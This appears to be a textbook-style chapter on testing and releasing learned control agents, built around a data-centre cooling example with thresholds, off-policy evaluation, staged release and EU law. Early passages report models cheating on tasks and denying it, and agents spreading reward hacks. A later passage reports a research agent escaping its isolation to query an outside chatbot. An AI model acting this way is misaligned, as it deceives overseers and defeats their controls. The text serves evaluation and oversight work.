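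Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

People and model judges reading the runs can miss cheating too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. For the maintenance assistant, the operator could plant a switch in the test system that marks a repair as confirmed without a visit, and log every use. This gives a reliable count of how often the agent uses the planted shortcut, but not of how often it uses others it may find by itself.

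Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if several agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty shared record, recurring in 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. An operator who runs several assistants should therefore remove rejected work from their shared record, since labeling it as rejected gives little protection.

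## Deciding whether to release the agent

By now the cooling operator has a return under nominal conditions, a grid of returns under shifts, an estimated failure rate and several attack results. The operator can use these to decide on release only if it set a threshold for each measure before testing, because anyone who sets a threshold afterwards already knows which values the agent can pass.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers of the most capable models specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one company's version. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often it fails. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently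 minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to their judgement, and a numerical limit would leave less. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards for its release.

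### A threshold for each measure

The cooling operator's thresholds and results might look like this (the numbers are invented). The last column compares each result with its requirement, and a value above 1 is a pass.

| Measure | Required | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean daily return, nominal conditions | At least 100 | 144 | 1.44 |
| Lowest mean return in the grid of load surges and thermometer errors | At least 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
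| Failed days, 95% upper bound | At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.47 in 1,000 | 2.13 |
| Failed days under the strongest attack | At most 5% | 4% | 1.25 |

The agent reaches only a third of the required worst-case return, yet its average ratio is 1.29, an apparently comfortable pass. Halving the attack result to 2% would raise the average to 1.60 without improving the agent's performance in a 40% surge. The operator therefore requires a pass on every row. A combined score is useful only for ranking candidates that have already met all the thresholds.

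The reference policy is a good source for the thresholds. Suppose the existing controller let the room overheat on 2 of the last 1,095 days. A limit of 1 day in 1,000 would then require the agent to do somewhat better. The limit also determines how long the test must be. By the 3/n rule, the operator needs at least 3,000 simulated days without a failure. The testers should choose the number of days beforehand. If they keep simulating until the bound falls below the limit, they will pass bad agents more than 5% of the time.

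Testing many candidates causes a similar problem. If 20 unacceptable agents each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The operator should run the chosen candidate through a new set of random days before relying on its result.

Deciding in advance what to do after a failed test also helps. The agent in the table might still be usable if it returns control of the room to the existing controller whenever the load rises by more than 30%. That combination is a different system from the one tested, so the operator has to test it too.

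### Retesting after a change

Software developers keep a regression test for every fault they have fixed and rerun it after each change to check that the fault has not returned. The searches in the invented test plan found 267 valid failures. At 20 seconds per simulated day, the operator can rerun all of them in about an hour and a half. Where chance affects the outcome, each case needs several runs.

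A language-model agent also needs retesting when its prompt, tools or harness change. *From AI Agent Demo to Production* (Yu, 2026) recommends using simulated users and automated test pipelines to catch failures in long conversations before deployment.

Developers may have trained the agent on the cases in a regression test, and that training can create new failures elsewhere, as it did in the fuzzing experiments. The operator therefore also needs tests that the developers have not seen. These run out quickly, because once a developer has studied a failure on one of them and changed the agent in response, that test belongs with the regression tests and somebody has to write a new one.

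Outside testers make it easier to keep tests hidden. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Hidden tests for a language model also have to be realistic, because the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

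A change to the reward needs extra care because it changes the units of the return, so a return of 120 after the repair may describe a better day than 144 did before. The operator should compare the old and new agents on measures that don't depend on the reward, such as kilowatt-hours saved and server temperatures. If the repair followed from a fault that the test oracle had missed, like the starved top shelves, the oracle needs correcting too. Some days that passed under the old rule may then count as failures.

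### Estimating the return from old logs

Before a new policy controls anything real, the operator can try to estimate its return from records of the old one. This is off-policy evaluation. The basic method uses the same correction as importance sampling for failure rates. It gives more weight to logged days on which the old policy happened to act as the new one would:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ, with wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | oₜ) / μ(aₜ | oₜ)

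Rᵢ is the return on logged day i, μ is the old policy, π is the new one, and the product runs over all the steps of the day. If at each step the old policy opens a valve with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6, then each step on which the old policy opened the valve multiplies the day's weight by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and every other step multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The weights average 1, so the estimate is unbiased. But over the 288 steps of a day, the weights become very uneven, even though the two policies are similar. A typical day has a weight of about 0.003, and a few extremely rare days have weights large enough to bring the average up to 1. At each step, the average squared factor is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04, and 1.04²⁸⁸ is about 80,000. Roughly 80,000 days of logs therefore give as much information as one day of running the new policy. Over an hour, or 12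 steps, the ratio is only 1.6, so the method can compare the policies over short stretches but misses effects that build up over the day.

Several refinements reduce the variance. Testers can divide by the sum of the weights instead of n, though this adds a small bias. They can also weight each reward only by the choices made up to that step, since later actions can't have affected it. "Doubly robust" estimators add a learned prediction of the return and use the weights to correct its errors.

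None of this helps if the old policy never took the actions the new one would take. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues had less than a year of logs from a rule-based controller (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The controller always took the same action in a given situation, and many of its settings never changed. For such a controller, the probability μ is zero for every other action, so the formula can't be used.

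The team instead used neural networks to predict the effects of actions. Because the actions in the logs hardly varied, the networks often predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions alone. Their errors on the logged data were still small, so an ordinary accuracy check would have passed a model that was no use for telling good actions from bad ones.

The researchers caught this with what they called unit tests. They took a real situation with two chillers running, changed the number to one, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers and past data led them to expect. They eventually had a few dozen such relationships, and combined them into one score:

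score = average over relationships r of [ average over situations of |predicted change − expected change| / norm_r ]

where norm_r puts the relationships on a common scale. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. It was far more informative than prediction error, but as an average it can conceal one badly wrong relationship among many good ones. It is also a test of the model's predictions, and an agent with a good score could still overheat a building.

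### Shadow running, limited release and fallback

In shadow running, the new policy receives live readings and computes actions, but the existing controller still runs the cooling. The operator can check whether readings arrive on time and in the right units, whether the policy computes actions fast enough, and how often its commands differ from the existing controller's. Two weeks of shadow running provide 4,032 decisions to compare.

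Faults of this kind are common. Luo and colleagues found sensors stuck on one value, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the safety limits. They also compared their agent's choices with the old controller's and found that some limits were too tight, preventing the agent from taking sensible actions that the old controller took.

Shadow running does not test the policy in a closed loop, so a policy that would drift into failure after three hours of control may look faultless at every step.

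In a limited release, the agent's actions affect the real system, but only a small part of it. An operator might first give the agent control of 2 of the 10 cooling units, during mild weather and working hours. The other eight will partly compensate for its mistakes, which makes this step safe but also makes the agent look better than it is. Each increase in the agent's share of the units is therefore a new test, because fewer units remain to compensate.

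Live trials are far too short to confirm a low failure rate. Zhan and colleagues reported 2,000 hours without a safety violation, but that is only about 83 days, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as one failure every four weeks. Evidence that an agent fails on no more than 1 day in 1,000 has to come mostly from simulation, and the live trial is mainly used to check the simulator.

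A fallback controller has to be ready to take over during any of these stages. The cooling operator could return the room to the existing controller as soon as a thermometer shows 30 °C, well below the 32 °C limit. Such a handover counts as a warning, not as a failed day.

The fallback needs its own tests because it has to take over from whatever state the agent leaves. In an invented example, the operator simulates 1,000 handovers at 30 °C, and the existing controller recovers every time. At 31 °C, it recovers in only 940 of 1,000. The fallback's trigger should also use sensors that the agent does not depend on, such as those inside the servers. Otherwise, an intruder who falsifies the cold-aisle readings would both mislead the agent and keep the fallback from starting.

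The hypothetical maintenance assistant has no conventional controller to fall back on. It can pass a ticket to a person, but it can't take back an e-mail or undo a technician's visit. A limited release could begin by letting it read records and draft messages, while requiring a person to approve every order, booking and change to a temperature limit.

### A trial in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, tested their agent in real buildings in 2021. One site was a university, where a single plant chilled water to cool several buildings. The other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent used a method similar to the one Google used in its own data centres, but it had to coordinate several chillers and adjust to demand that changed with the number of people in the buildings.

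Every five minutes, the agent received 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings. All of them satisfied 59 fixed rules about permitted actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperature. The agent kept a combination only if, for every such quantity,

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit and α was 1. For example, if the limit is 7 °C and the networks predict 6.8 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent rejects the combination. The more the networks disagree, the further the agent stays from the limit. From the remaining combinations it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but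 uncertain one in order to learn more.

The safeguards did not depend on these predictions being right. The building's own control system checked every command and could change it. The agent gained control only after a human operator flipped a switch, and it lost control automatically if it exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could switch the agent off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

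To measure the savings, the researchers let the agent and the old controller run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, then averaged the differences, weighting each combination of temperature and demand by how often it occurred.

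*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the agent saved 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. The agent stayed within its limits about as often as the old controller, which also exceeded them at times, partly because some limits were too strict. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the agent might save more at an average plant.

The trial's design makes the savings credible, but it doesn't show which parts of the system produced them. Savings rose over time as the researchers retrained the networks daily and fixed software, but they could not separate the effects of more data, better software and cooler weather. Savings were also smaller at high temperatures and loads, when the equipment runs near full capacity and leaves less to optimise. For an operator worried about heat waves, the relevant savings are the ones under those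 conditions, not the 9% or 13%.

A chiller's internal thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main one, so the agent learned to set that chiller 2 °F higher to reach the target water temperature. This saved energy while staying within the limits. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would make the water too warm until the agent adapted. Routine maintenance can therefore cause a distribution shift and should trigger a retest.

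### How far simulator results carry over

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, and noted that most earlier studies of learned building control had tested it only in simulation. Direct comparisons of simulated and real performance are therefore hard to find for cooling. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018), a learned policy beat the built-in controller of a simulated data centre by 22%. This is well above the 9% and 13% measured in real buildings, but the plants, old controllers and learning methods all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

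In robotics, Chen and colleagues describe mismatches between simulation and hardware as a longstanding problem that can substantially reduce a policy's performance. The size of the drop depends on the machine and the simulator, so each operator has to measure it.

The cooling operator can check the simulator during limited release by feeding it the real weather, load and commands and comparing its temperatures with the measured ones. Suppose the real daily peaks are on average 0.6 °C higher than the simulated ones. A simulated day that peaks above 31.4 °C should then count as a failure, since the real room would probably pass 32 °C. Rescoring the 10,000 simulated days might raise the number of failures from one to nine. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from 0.47 to 1.57 in 1,000, and the agent would no longer meet the threshold. In this invented example, an error that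 hardly affects the estimated savings reverses the release decision.

A correction measured on mild days may be too small for hot ones. It also goes out of date when the chillers' performance changes. In the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, dirt and mineral deposits reduced performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it immediately. Operators have to repeat the comparison after such changes.

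### What European law and the standards require

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both their own and those of their surroundings, and the means can include backup and fail-safe plans. They must also withstand attempts by outsiders to manipulate them, including, where relevant, through adversarial inputs and poisoned training data.

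Developers of systems that keep learning after release must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside changes such as a new X-ray machine that produces different images.

The article contains no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions among the ways to demonstrate compliance.

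These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. They apply to providers who put a system on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. A system already in use before the relevant start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

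Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, so the cooling operator has to decide whether the agent is one. Under the amended Act, a system used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that only saves electricity, in a room with an independent safety system, probably falls outside the definition. It could fall within the definition if overheating would shut down an emergency service's servers.

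Two other changes matter for control policies. The 2026 regulation took machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and equivalent requirements are to follow under the separate machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Its provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

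Voluntary standards give more help with how to test an agent than with how many failures to accept, which the operator still has to decide. ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness, and the second explains how to use formal methods, which include the verification of single decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework that organisations measure a system under conditions similar to those of its deployment and document the results. NIST also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that can help in writing a threat model.

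### Safety cases and staged reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of industries like aviation.

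OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before internal deployment, testers replay records of past coding work to see how the new model tends to behave, much as the cooling operator uses old logs. Employees then use the model for real work outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use and runs more tests, including external tests for the most capable models.

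A fallback has to stop an agent quickly as well as detect problems. In September 2026, for example, a research agent found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the job ran for hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop it. For its most advanced models, output also stops if the central control fails.

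The same kind of argument can be written for the cooled room. Its main claim is that the agent will fail on no more than 1 day in 1,000, and that claim depends on several others:

- The agent meets the limit in simulation.
- The simulator's temperatures are accurate enough, or the testers have corrected for their error.
- The existing controller can recover the room after any handover.
- Very large surges in load occur on no more than 1 day in 4,000.

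The operator has test results for the first three but only 1,095 days of logs for the last. By the earlier estimate, those logs are consistent with a failure rate of 11 in 10,000 days, just over the limit. More simulated days would not show whether the true rate is within the limit. The operator could look for load records from similar data centres, or let the existing controller handle every large surge once tests have shown that it can.
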